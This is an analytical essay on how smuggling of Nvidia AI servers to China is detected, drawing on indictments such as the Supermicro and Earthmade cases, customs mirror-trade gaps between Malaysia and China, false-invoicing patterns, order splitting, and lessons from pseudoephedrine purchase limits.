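A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, about two years after the alleged conduct ended. He pleaded not guilty on 5 October. The judge granted bail of about $1.5 million and barred him from opening new bank accounts or transferring more than $10,000 without permission.

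### The Supermicro case

The largest payments probably looked the most ordinary. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the Californian server manufacturer Supermicro, along with its Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian buyer, called only Company-1, that bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

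Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said on the day of the charges that it had suspended the two employees and ended its relationship with the contractor (Supermicro, 2026). *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Sun has since changed his plea to guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and the judge set a trial for 2 November 2026 (ServerNews, *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

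Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The banks would have seen large dollar payments to a well-known manufacturer from a customer in a region that was building many data centres. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) estimates that Company-1 provided about 5% of Supermicro's revenue over the period. That makes it a big customer, but AI server makers have other big customers too.

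Company-1's own bank was much better placed to detect the scheme, because it could have seen where the company's $2.5 billion came from. Prosecutors have not publicly identified the source. If the Chinese buyers paid in advance, their money would have reached Company-1 shortly before Company-1 paid Supermicro, much as Fortune Global's deposit reached Hao Global. Any report the bank filed would have gone to a financial intelligence unit in Southeast Asia, not to FinCEN.

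The same bank could see Company-1's account, which Supermicro and its auditors could not, so it could have checked one of the alleged forgeries. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false leases to persuade Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. If Company-1 had leased that space and run tens of thousands of GPUs there, its account would have shown payments for rent and matching electricity bills.

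### What first exposed the smuggling

Court papers contain many bank records but very little about what led investigators to look for them. The table adds a fifth US case, against Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English, in which the first objections are on record.

| Case | What first exposed it | Checks by sellers or manufacturers | Stops and inspections by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Not public | Not public | Law enforcement stopped two of four exports |
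| Hao Global | Not public for the Atlanta stop; a tip for the New Jersey warehouse | Lenovo asked about the user and received false answers | Commerce agents detained goods in Atlanta and New Jersey |
| Earthmade | Not public | Manufacturers received false end-user documents | Not public |
| Supermicro | Not public | Holds and audits, which the defendants allegedly undermined | Commerce inspected Company-1's purchases in December 2025 |
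| Zheng, Kelly and English | Seller's compliance review, then the chip maker's failed check | Both raised objections | Not public |

The table lists no suspicious activity reports (SARs), but that proves very little because SARs are confidential. An investigator who starts from a SAR normally uses the underlying account records in court, so the indictment looks the same as if the case had begun with an informant and the bank records had come later. The $50 million traced to Hao Global therefore shows that financial evidence helped prove the case, but not whether it helped start it.

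The only tip on record concerned pallets in a warehouse, where people on site could see them. The complaint does not identify the source. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that somebody had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart", and pointed to a bill in Congress that would encourage whistleblowers. Rewards would be a cheap complement to bank surveillance, since each of these schemes needed packers, drivers or brokers who knew what was in the boxes.

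Sellers' questions were most effective when someone followed up on them. In the Zheng case, English ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In January 2024, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about compliance. The Department of Justice says the seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February, the company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried and failed to verify the Thai user. The buyers never received the GPUs, according to an Nvidia statement in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

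Supermicro's compliance staff also asked questions and placed holds on Company-1's shipments as its orders grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. Before the Commerce inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas while surveillance cameras recorded them. These methods can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels, but probably not one who asks to see the servers running.

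Official export records can also expose a pattern, usually after the goods have left. Tom's Hardware reports that in a separate case against ALX Solutions, a California company, investigators found that a December 2024 shipment followed at least 20 others to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The owners allegedly set up the company soon after the US controls began.

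Agents may have reached Earthmade through the Supermicro case, though no public court document confirms this. At Lui's bail hearing, his lawyer said Lui had known since 2025 that authorities were investigating an associate in New York, whose case involved $2.5 billion. The figure and the city match the Supermicro case. An earlier lead seems to have gone unused. In March 2024, two and a half years before the indictment, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 servers from Lui's order had gone to China.

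Even the quickest of these cases was slow compared with a training run. Hao Global's first 60 baseboards, which held 480 H100s if full, left for Singapore 91 days before agents stopped the second shipment in Atlanta. That many H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed training limit, in about 60 days, so a buyer who had them running within a month could have finished before the stop. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more that frontier development needs. This is reassuring if the training limit is loose, but much less so if a few hundred GPUs are enough to reach it.

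Courts in Asia are now hearing cases too. Singapore's prosecutors have charged four people with fraud, accusing them of misrepresenting themselves to obtain servers with Nvidia chips and then rerouting the servers to China. One of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun of Aperia Group, also faces money-laundering accusations and has pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). Because fraud depends on deceiving the seller, Singapore can bring the charge without enforcing American export law. The same approach could work against a covert buyer who lied to a supplier in a country that had not yet passed a ban. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

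### How much smuggling goes undetected

Prosecutions cover only people who were caught. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, or enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents of chips that have gone missing or that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted. Epoch reduces that total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling was detected, with a median of 25%. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

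The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first estimate.

The detection rate dominates the first estimate. Epoch's medians imply that about 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after it has discounted the allegations, since 530,000 × 25% ≈ 130,000. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the rate gives very different totals:

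| Assumed share detected | Implied total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch says it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these crimes resemble chip smuggling more than drug trafficking does, because of the financial fraud involved. The comparison is reasonable but loose, since a tax authority receives a return from every taxpayer and can audit a random sample, which nobody does for GPU buyers. Epoch also gives the range inconsistently, as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

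Other estimates give Epoch's less support than they seem to, because they are not independent of it. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch's interval. But he built on an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch modelled its black-market calculation on the same work. Any mistake in the think tank's assumptions about sellers would probably affect all three estimates.

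Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, five months before the Earthmade indictment, and did not list the case. At about $35,000 per GPU, $300 million would buy roughly 8,600 H100s. Smuggling on that scale had therefore stayed out of the public record for at least a year and a half, which confirms that Epoch was right to add an allowance for undetected cases. The case does not show how large that allowance should be, since 8,600 chips would raise the 282,000 already alleged by only 3%.

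Epoch's rate has two further limitations when applied to a covert cluster. First, it counts detection at any time and by any means. About two-fifths of the 282,000 come from press investigations rather than criminal charges, and a scheme that comes to light after three years counts as fully detected, because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals the earlier shipments. Second, the rate is per chip, not per buyer. Two cases, Supermicro and the disputed importer Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list. If investigators are more likely to notice schemes of that size, somebody who bought 10,000 chips only once would face a lower chance of detection than 25%.

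## The missing server exports from Malaysia to China

Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate on indictments, press investigations and assumptions about detection. In September 2026 it published evidence from customs statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote the earlier estimate, called the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

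The difference is $3.2 billion. At the 2024 price of $281,000 per server, that would buy about 11,400 servers containing 91,000 H100s. Newer chips would give more computing power for the money. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case supplied about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000. The gap could equal 14% to 27% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates smugglers took into China. The two figures should not be added together, because they may include many of the same servers.

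### Two records of the same trade

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's trade statistics and as an import in China's. Analysts subtract one figure from the other for a given product and period, a method often called mirror analysis. When China's figure is much larger, goods have arrived that Malaysia never recorded as exports to China.

Smuggling can produce such a gap because the Malaysian exporter has more reason to lie than the Chinese importer. Anyone who sends restricted Nvidia servers from Malaysia to China is evading US controls, and since July 2025 has also needed a Malaysian permit. In China, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal, although Beijing has discouraged purchases of some American chips.

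But honest trade produces gaps too, and Epoch's phrase "consistent with" allows for that. One cause is freight. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* values Malaysia's exports "free on board", which excludes international freight and insurance, while import figures normally include both. Even if those costs added 10%, China's $3.8 billion would correspond to about $3.45 billion at the Malaysian border, and the gap would still be $2.85 billion. For AI servers, the addition should be far smaller than 10%. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so even at $10 a kilogram, air freight would cost $1,300, less than 0.5% of the price.

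Shipping time also explains little of the gap. A server that leaves Malaysia on 30 December may not reach China until January, but over two years this affects only the shipments at the start and end of the period. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a whole month's mismatch would account for 5% of the gap.

Indirect routes are a more serious problem. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia, even if everyone reports honestly. The American think tank AEI points out that UN statistics also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that travels from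 one to the other counts as an export.

The same rule can hide smuggling. If a Taiwanese-made server passes through Malaysia, China should record it as Taiwanese, so the server will not appear in the $3.8 billion unless somebody declares it as Malaysian. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help show how much of the gap is due to indirect routes. If those exports came to only a few hundred million dollars, they could not explain $3.2 billion.

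### What customs codes can separate

The remaining innocent cause is classification. Most countries classify goods using the same six-digit product codes, from the Harmonized System. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) identifies three codes that cover most hardware for AI data centres.

| Code | Official category | Example |
|---|---|---|
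| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds the GPUs inside a server |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia GeForce graphics card |

Customs authorities sometimes record the same goods under different codes. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other in these three codes combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, but Taiwan recorded higher values for the other two codes. Comparing 8471.50 alone would have shown a large gap, even though the totals were about the same. Malaysia might likewise record goods as parts that China records as servers, so a fair comparison has to add up all three codes for both countries.

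None of the codes distinguishes an AI server from an ordinary one. Some countries add their own digits, but these vary by country and may still fail to identify the goods. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, yet its recorded GPU imports are far below what Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is because GPUs often arrive inside graphics cards or servers. Broader categories are even less precise. When Tom's Hardware examined Taiwan's growing computer exports to Malaysia in 2025, the public data combined cheap notebooks with AI servers.

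Quantities can help where countries publish them. Suppose Malaysia exports 10,000 machines under one code, of which 9,000 are ordinary servers worth $10,000 each and 1,000 are AI servers worth $281,000 each. The average price is $37,100, nearly four times that of an ordinary server. An analyst could infer that some machines were very expensive, but not which ones or who bought them.

### False invoices, with and without laundering

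Trade-based money laundering also relies on falsified trade documents. The table shows how the four basic techniques that FATF described in a 2006 report would work with AI servers. In each example, the buyer and seller collude to move money to the seller.

| Technique | What happens | Extra money moved |
|---|---|---|
| False price | The seller ships a $281,000 server and invoices $481,000 | $200,000 |
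| False quantity | The seller invoices ten servers and ships six | $1.12 million |
| False description | The seller invoices an AI server and ships an ordinary one worth $10,000 | $271,000 |
| Repeated invoicing | The seller ships one server and invoices it three times through different banks | $562,000 |

The first three also work in reverse. If the seller invoices only $81,000 for the $281,000 server, the buyer can resell it and keep $200,000 of value that never appeared as a payment.

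Covert buyers of AI chips usually pay what the chips cost, whereas launderers need the payment to differ from the value of the goods. The buyers instead lie about what is being shipped, where it is going and who will use it. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million, in an airport's free trade zone, described in the paperwork as computer parts (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)). In October, officers found 30 more servers, worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). Officials suspect that one syndicate was behind both shipments.

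This difference matters for the software that banks and customs agencies use to look for false prices. A filter that flags any H100 server invoiced at more than 50% above or below $281,000 would catch the launderer's $481,000 invoice. It would miss the covert buyer, who pays $281,000, and the launderer who sends the same correctly priced invoice three times. A much tighter filter would flag ordinary variation in prices. For example, Gameblog's *Un PDG californien de la tech arrêté* reports another alleged batch in the Earthmade case of 100 H100 servers worth just over $22 million, or about $220,000 each, 22% less than the $281,000 in the order used here.

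Price filters can still help detect smuggling. Epoch says that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would put the same server at roughly $420,000 to $560,000. A truthful invoice for that final sale would look overpriced. But a filter can flag the price only if the goods are identified as H100 servers, which a false description would prevent.

Comparing declarations with payments is more promising. If an exporter declares 30 AI servers as $500,000 of electric components, the price may look normal for components, but the buyer still has to pay about $12.2 million for the servers. An agency with both the customs declaration and the bank record could see the difference. If the exporter instead declares the full $12.2 million, customs can ask why the components are worth so much per kilogram. This supports Wasil and colleagues' proposal to combine financial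 and customs data, but the comparison depends on investigators matching a payment to the right shipment.

### The dispute over trade gaps

Economists have long disagreed about how much illicit trade these gaps reveal. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington think tank, popularized the method by adding up gaps across developing countries and estimating illicit flows of around $1 trillion a year. Critics such as the economist Volker Nitsch have argued that such totals rest on arbitrary assumptions and include gaps caused by ordinary statistical errors rather than crime.

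The way analysts add up the gaps can make this worse. Suppose recording errors make one country's exports look $100 million too low and another's $100 million too high. The errors cancel out, but a method that counts only missing exports will report $100 million of illicit trade. An analyst who searches hundreds of country pairs and picks the largest gap can also mistake recording errors for illicit trade. Malaysia is a less arbitrary choice, since several indictments had already described it as a transit point for smuggled servers.

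This method can produce large errors, as it did with South African gold. In 2016, the UN trade body UNCTAD reported that tens of billions of dollars' worth of gold exports were missing from South Africa's records. Critics replied that South Africa had published much of its gold trade separately, without assigning it to the buying countries. This reporting practice accounted for most of the gap that had looked like crime. Malaysia's missing server exports could have a similar explanation, perhaps in how Malaysia records goods that pass through free trade zones.

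Defenders of the method reply that it also misses a lot of false invoicing, because when both traders use the same false invoice, the two countries record the same value and no gap appears. They can also point to research on whether gaps appear where people have a motive to cheat. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. The gap rose by about 3% for each percentage point of tax on a product, a pattern that freight costs alone would not produce.

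Fisman and Wei's 2009 study of smuggled antiques is an even closer parallel. Many countries restrict exports of cultural property, but an importer in the United States often has less reason to hide the shipment. They found that the gap between recorded US imports and the source country's recorded exports was larger for more corrupt countries. They found no such pattern for toys from the same countries.

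A similar test using laptops would make the Malaysian finding much more persuasive. Laptops travel through many of the same ports and face the same freight and timing problems, but nobody needs to smuggle them into China. If China's and Malaysia's figures for laptops roughly agreed while their figures for servers differed by a factor of six, routine errors would be a poor explanation. It would also help to check whether the gap grew when the United States tightened its export controls. Without such comparisons, the $3.2 billion figure is a good reason to investigate, but a rather weak estimate of how much was smuggled.

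### Records of individual shipments

National totals do not include companies' names, but records of individual shipments often do. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that it believes traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, which is slightly less than the price of one eight-GPU H100 server.

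Two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments. Some of the chips had gone from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing facilities give a plausible reason for the trip. Several valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. These red flags are useful because software can check for them without knowing the market price of a GPU.

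C4ADS's total is less than 0.5% of Epoch's gap, even though C4ADS covered more countries and a longer period. The two findings are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, and it says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. AI servers declared as electric components, for example, will not appear in a search for "H100". The method therefore works best on smugglers who were careless or saw no need to hide. An earlier search by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found only six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia.

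Even accurate shipment records may not show which chips were shipped. The data company WireScreen found that a Chinese reseller advertising Nvidia servers on Telegram had shipped servers and semiconductors to Russian companies. But the records did not identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

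### From a gap to a buyer

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Bloomberg had identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, checked those numbers against its records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). Gigabyte said it did not know how the system had reached Shanghai. The serial numbers made it possible to trace this system to a specific customer, which cannot be done from the $3.2 billion total for missing exports.

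Malaysia's government seems to need the same kind of information. That month, its trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its KYC records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysian officials had also spent months trying to find out whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the disputed chip importer, had re-exported any of its servers.

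Governments could learn more than outside researchers by sharing customs records. Customs agencies hold the declarations behind the published totals, including the names of importers and exporters. If China and Malaysia compared their declarations, they could find the specific shipments that only one country recorded. China has little reason to help enforce American export controls, but a treaty it had signed could require it to share these records.

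Delay would still limit what they could do about a covert cluster. Epoch published its finding more than eight months after the end of the period it covered, and 32 months after the beginning. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Monthly monitoring would be quicker, but a small purchase might not stand out. Those 10,000 chips would cost $350 million, about 11% of the Malaysian gap. A purchase of 1,000 chips would be about 1% of the gap, and disagreements over product codes could easily hide a difference that small.

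Some covert training would leave no trade gap. Chips never cross a border if a company buys and uses them in the country where they were made. Foreign users can also travel to where the chips are. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). Customs statistics would correctly show those servers staying in Malaysia.

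A worldwide ban could also make smuggling harder to see in trade statistics, because importers would have as much reason to lie as exporters. Today, a Chinese importer can often declare servers truthfully. Under a ban, if both the importer and the exporter declared the servers as adapters, the two countries' statistics would agree. Inspectors would then need to compare the chips that manufacturers had sold into each country with the chips they could find there.

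## Splitting a large purchase into many small ones

A buyer who needs 10,000 GPUs could have forty companies order 250 each, from different sellers and over several months. Money launderers have long divided cash deposits in a similar way, and US law makes that a crime in itself. No such law covers chip purchases, so detection depends largely on whether somebody connects the orders.

### Structuring and cash

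Someone with $45,000 in cash could try to avoid the $10,000 cash report by making five deposits of $9,000. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring, in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans dividing a transaction to evade the report, even if the money itself is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Similar rules cover cash payments to businesses and cash carried across the border.

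None of this applies to GPU purchases, because buyers pay by wire and US banks have no general duty to report large wires. So a company that splits one order into several is not evading any report. It may be lying to a seller or breaking export law, but prosecutors would have to prove those offences separately.

The Treasury could change this without new legislation. The U.S. Code also lets it order banks and other businesses in a particular area to report transfers of funds above an amount it chooses. For example, it might order banks in California to report every wire above $1 million to a distributor of AI servers. The structuring offence extends to these orders, so a buyer who divided a $5 million payment into six to avoid the report would be committing a crime. But these orders apply only to businesses in the United States, so they would not cover a Malaysian company that paid a Taiwanese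 manufacturer through banks in Asia.

### Checks that depend on size

Sellers look harder at large orders. According to a press report quoted by Epoch AI, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese electrical appliance company, and the size of the order triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes the order as servers containing 2,400 H100s. The inspection apparently did not stop the diversion, since Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips and excludes diversions known to have failed. The story relies on the word of a broker using an alias, and it is unclear how small an order would have escaped inspection.

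CNAS describes two likely smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front and buy large numbers directly from server builders or chip makers. A large order needs a more convincing buyer. Small orders seem to be common. One vendor in China told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, although another described a single order of 2,000.

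Buyers have less scope to avoid export licensing by splitting orders than they might have had under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which contained an exception for small amounts of computing power. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. It formally withdrew the rule and its exception in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Until then, exporters needed licences to ship chips to about 40 countries, and to supply companies headquartered in China and certain other countries wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with US headquarters or a US parent, whatever the quantity. Other buyers in those countries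 still need a licence if they divide an order.

The rule does have one size threshold. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. These would cost about $26 million at the 2024 price and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days at 40% utilisation.

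The Bureau anticipated splitting and applied the threshold to the combined computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to work as one, but lists how to add up computing power as an issue companies should consider commenting on. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) advises operators to keep a running total for each group of related customers. This is more useful than checking each contract, but an operator cannot see what the same group rents from an unrelated company.

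Banks set their own thresholds for monitoring payments and generally keep them confidential, partly so that customers cannot stay just below them. Banks also compare each payment with the customer's usual business, so splitting works less well against a bank than against a seller with a fixed limit. An order of 250 H100s costs $8.75 million, and a buyer who split a purchase among 40 new companies would need a plausible reason for each one to spend that much.

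### The chance of catching one order in forty

Suppose each order has a 2% chance of a serious check, and a check on one order does not affect the chance of a check on any other. The chance of at least one check is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per order and n is the number of orders:

- 10,000 GPUs ÷ 250 per order = 40 orders
- 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, the chance that every order escapes a check
- 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, or about 55%

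The 2% chance of a check per order is an assumption. If the chance were 0.5%, the probability of at least one check would fall to 18%, and at 5% it would rise to 87%.

Smaller orders help the buyer only if the chance of a check falls faster than the size of the order. If orders of 125 carry a 1% chance each, the buyer needs 80 of them, and the chance of at least one check is still 55%. If the chance per order falls to 0.5%, the overall chance is 33%. Splitting can defeat a fixed threshold because an order just below it may receive no check at all. Random checks discourage splitting. If a seller inspects 2% of all orders regardless of size, dividing the purchase into 80 orders raises the chance of at least one inspection to 80%.

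A check also has to lead to the other 39 orders. The table keeps the 2% chance and changes the other assumptions.

| What happens with the 40 orders | Chance of exposing the whole purchase |
|---|---|
| Checks are independent, and any check exposes all the orders | 55% |
| As above, but the buyer's story survives half of the checks | 33% |
| Investigators connect the orders only after checks on two of them | 19% |
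| Five sellers take eight orders each, and each seller checks all eight or none | 10% |
| All 40 orders receive a check or none does | 2% |
| Checks are independent, and each exposes only its own order | Practically zero |

The lower rows are more realistic than they may look, because checks by one seller are unlikely to be independent. A seller that accepts a false end-user document in January will probably accept a similar one in February. In the last row, investigators still have a 55% chance of finding something, but it will usually be one order of 250 chips, or 2.5% of the purchase. They might reasonably treat it as a small case and close it.

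The Hao Global case gives some support to the optimistic assumption that discovering one order exposes the rest. The court papers cover an earlier order as well as the one that agents stopped. This works best when one company places all the orders. Investigators would have much less to follow if the orders came from forty companies with different names and banks.

Even in the best case, exposure may come late. If the buyer places one order a week, the chance that anyone has checked an order does not pass 50% until the 35th order, when the buyer has ordered 8,750 chips. After four orders, the buyer has 1,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 29 days. By the time that run finished, the buyer would have placed about eight orders, with a 15% chance that anyone had checked one.

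### The precedent of pseudoephedrine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines, is the main ingredient of methamphetamine made in small American laboratories. Governments limited how much each person could buy, and methamphetamine makers responded by recruiting more buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the results.

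According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), police recorded more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004, counting dump sites and seized equipment as well as working labs. That year, states began to restrict sales of medicines used to make the drug. A 2006 federal law moved these medicines behind the counter, limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and required shops to record buyers' names and addresses. Incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials attributed most of the drop to the restrictions.

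By 2010 the number had climbed back above 15,000. Officials blamed a simpler production method that needed less pseudoephedrine, and "smurfing", in which people each buy the legal maximum and pool their purchases. Tennessee Comptroller (2013) describes producers paying the buyers. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100.

Many states adopted electronic logs that checked a customer's purchases across shops and blocked sales above the limit. In 2011 the main system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states and allowed 15.5 million. But incidents did not fall in the states that had used electronic tracking longest. Kentucky introduced it in June 2008, and incidents there rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Tracking may still have helped, because the new production method was spreading at the same time and incidents might have risen even faster without it.

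One group in Tennessee shows why the logs missed so much. At least eight people used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the system blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Police found the group through a routine traffic stop. Eight people using their real names could have bought 648 grams in the same period without exceeding the federal monthly limit. The log enforced the limit on each identity but did not show that the buyers were working together.

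Police in Tennessee and Indiana told GAO that blocking sales also made suspects harder to identify and removed an easy basis for search warrants. They said their older systems, which recorded excessive purchases without stopping them, had produced better leads. The logs were most useful when police already had a name. In one case, a task force put a watch on a known suspect, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. This is a reason to give chip sellers the option of quietly reporting a suspicious order instead of refusing it, though completing the sale puts more chips in the buyer's hands.

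Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for every purchase. After adjusting for other factors, GAO estimated that the rate of lab incidents in Oregon fell by more than 90%, although two earlier studies had disagreed and incidents also fell sharply in neighbouring states. Buyers could still cross the border, and customers with Mississippi identification made over 172,000 purchases in nearby states, some of them probably for ordinary colds. A register of approved facilities under an AI ban would resemble the prescription rule, since it would require permission for each buyer instead of limiting each order. If some countries stayed outside the ban, buyers could likewise make their purchases there.

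Chips should be easier to control than cold medicine. There are far fewer purchases to examine, each is worth millions of dollars, and a buyer needs a company and a bank account. Servers also have serial numbers and stay in use for years, while the pseudoephedrine in cold medicine is used up in making methamphetamine.

### Connecting the orders

Suppose the 40 companies use five delivery addresses, with eight companies at each, and eight sellers each supply one company per address. Each seller sees five seemingly unrelated customers buying 250 chips each. A combined list of all the sales would show 2,000 chips, worth $70 million, going to each address. Finding that pattern takes three kinds of information, which different organisations now hold.

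Identity records can link buyer companies that share an owner, director or telephone number. Sellers would need to collect these details in a standard form, because the same person's name may appear in several spellings or alphabets. False identities would defeat a simple comparison of names, as they did in Tennessee, so someone also has to verify the buyers' documents.

Delivery addresses are harder to disguise, since the chips eventually have to be in one place or at least connected. But the first address may belong to a freight forwarder that serves hundreds of honest companies, and treating them all as one buyer would produce many false alarms. Investigators need to know where the servers are finally installed. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those disclosures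 would help investigators check what buyers told sellers.

Serial numbers can link the machines from a split purchase. If inspectors find 1,000 chips in a warehouse and the manufacturers' records show that they were sold to four different buyers, inspectors have reason to ask the buyers why the chips are in one place. Inspectors should read the numbers from running machines rather than from labels, because labels were allegedly swapped in the Supermicro case. Manufacturers would also have to share their records with a common register of chip sales, because each one can trace only its own products.

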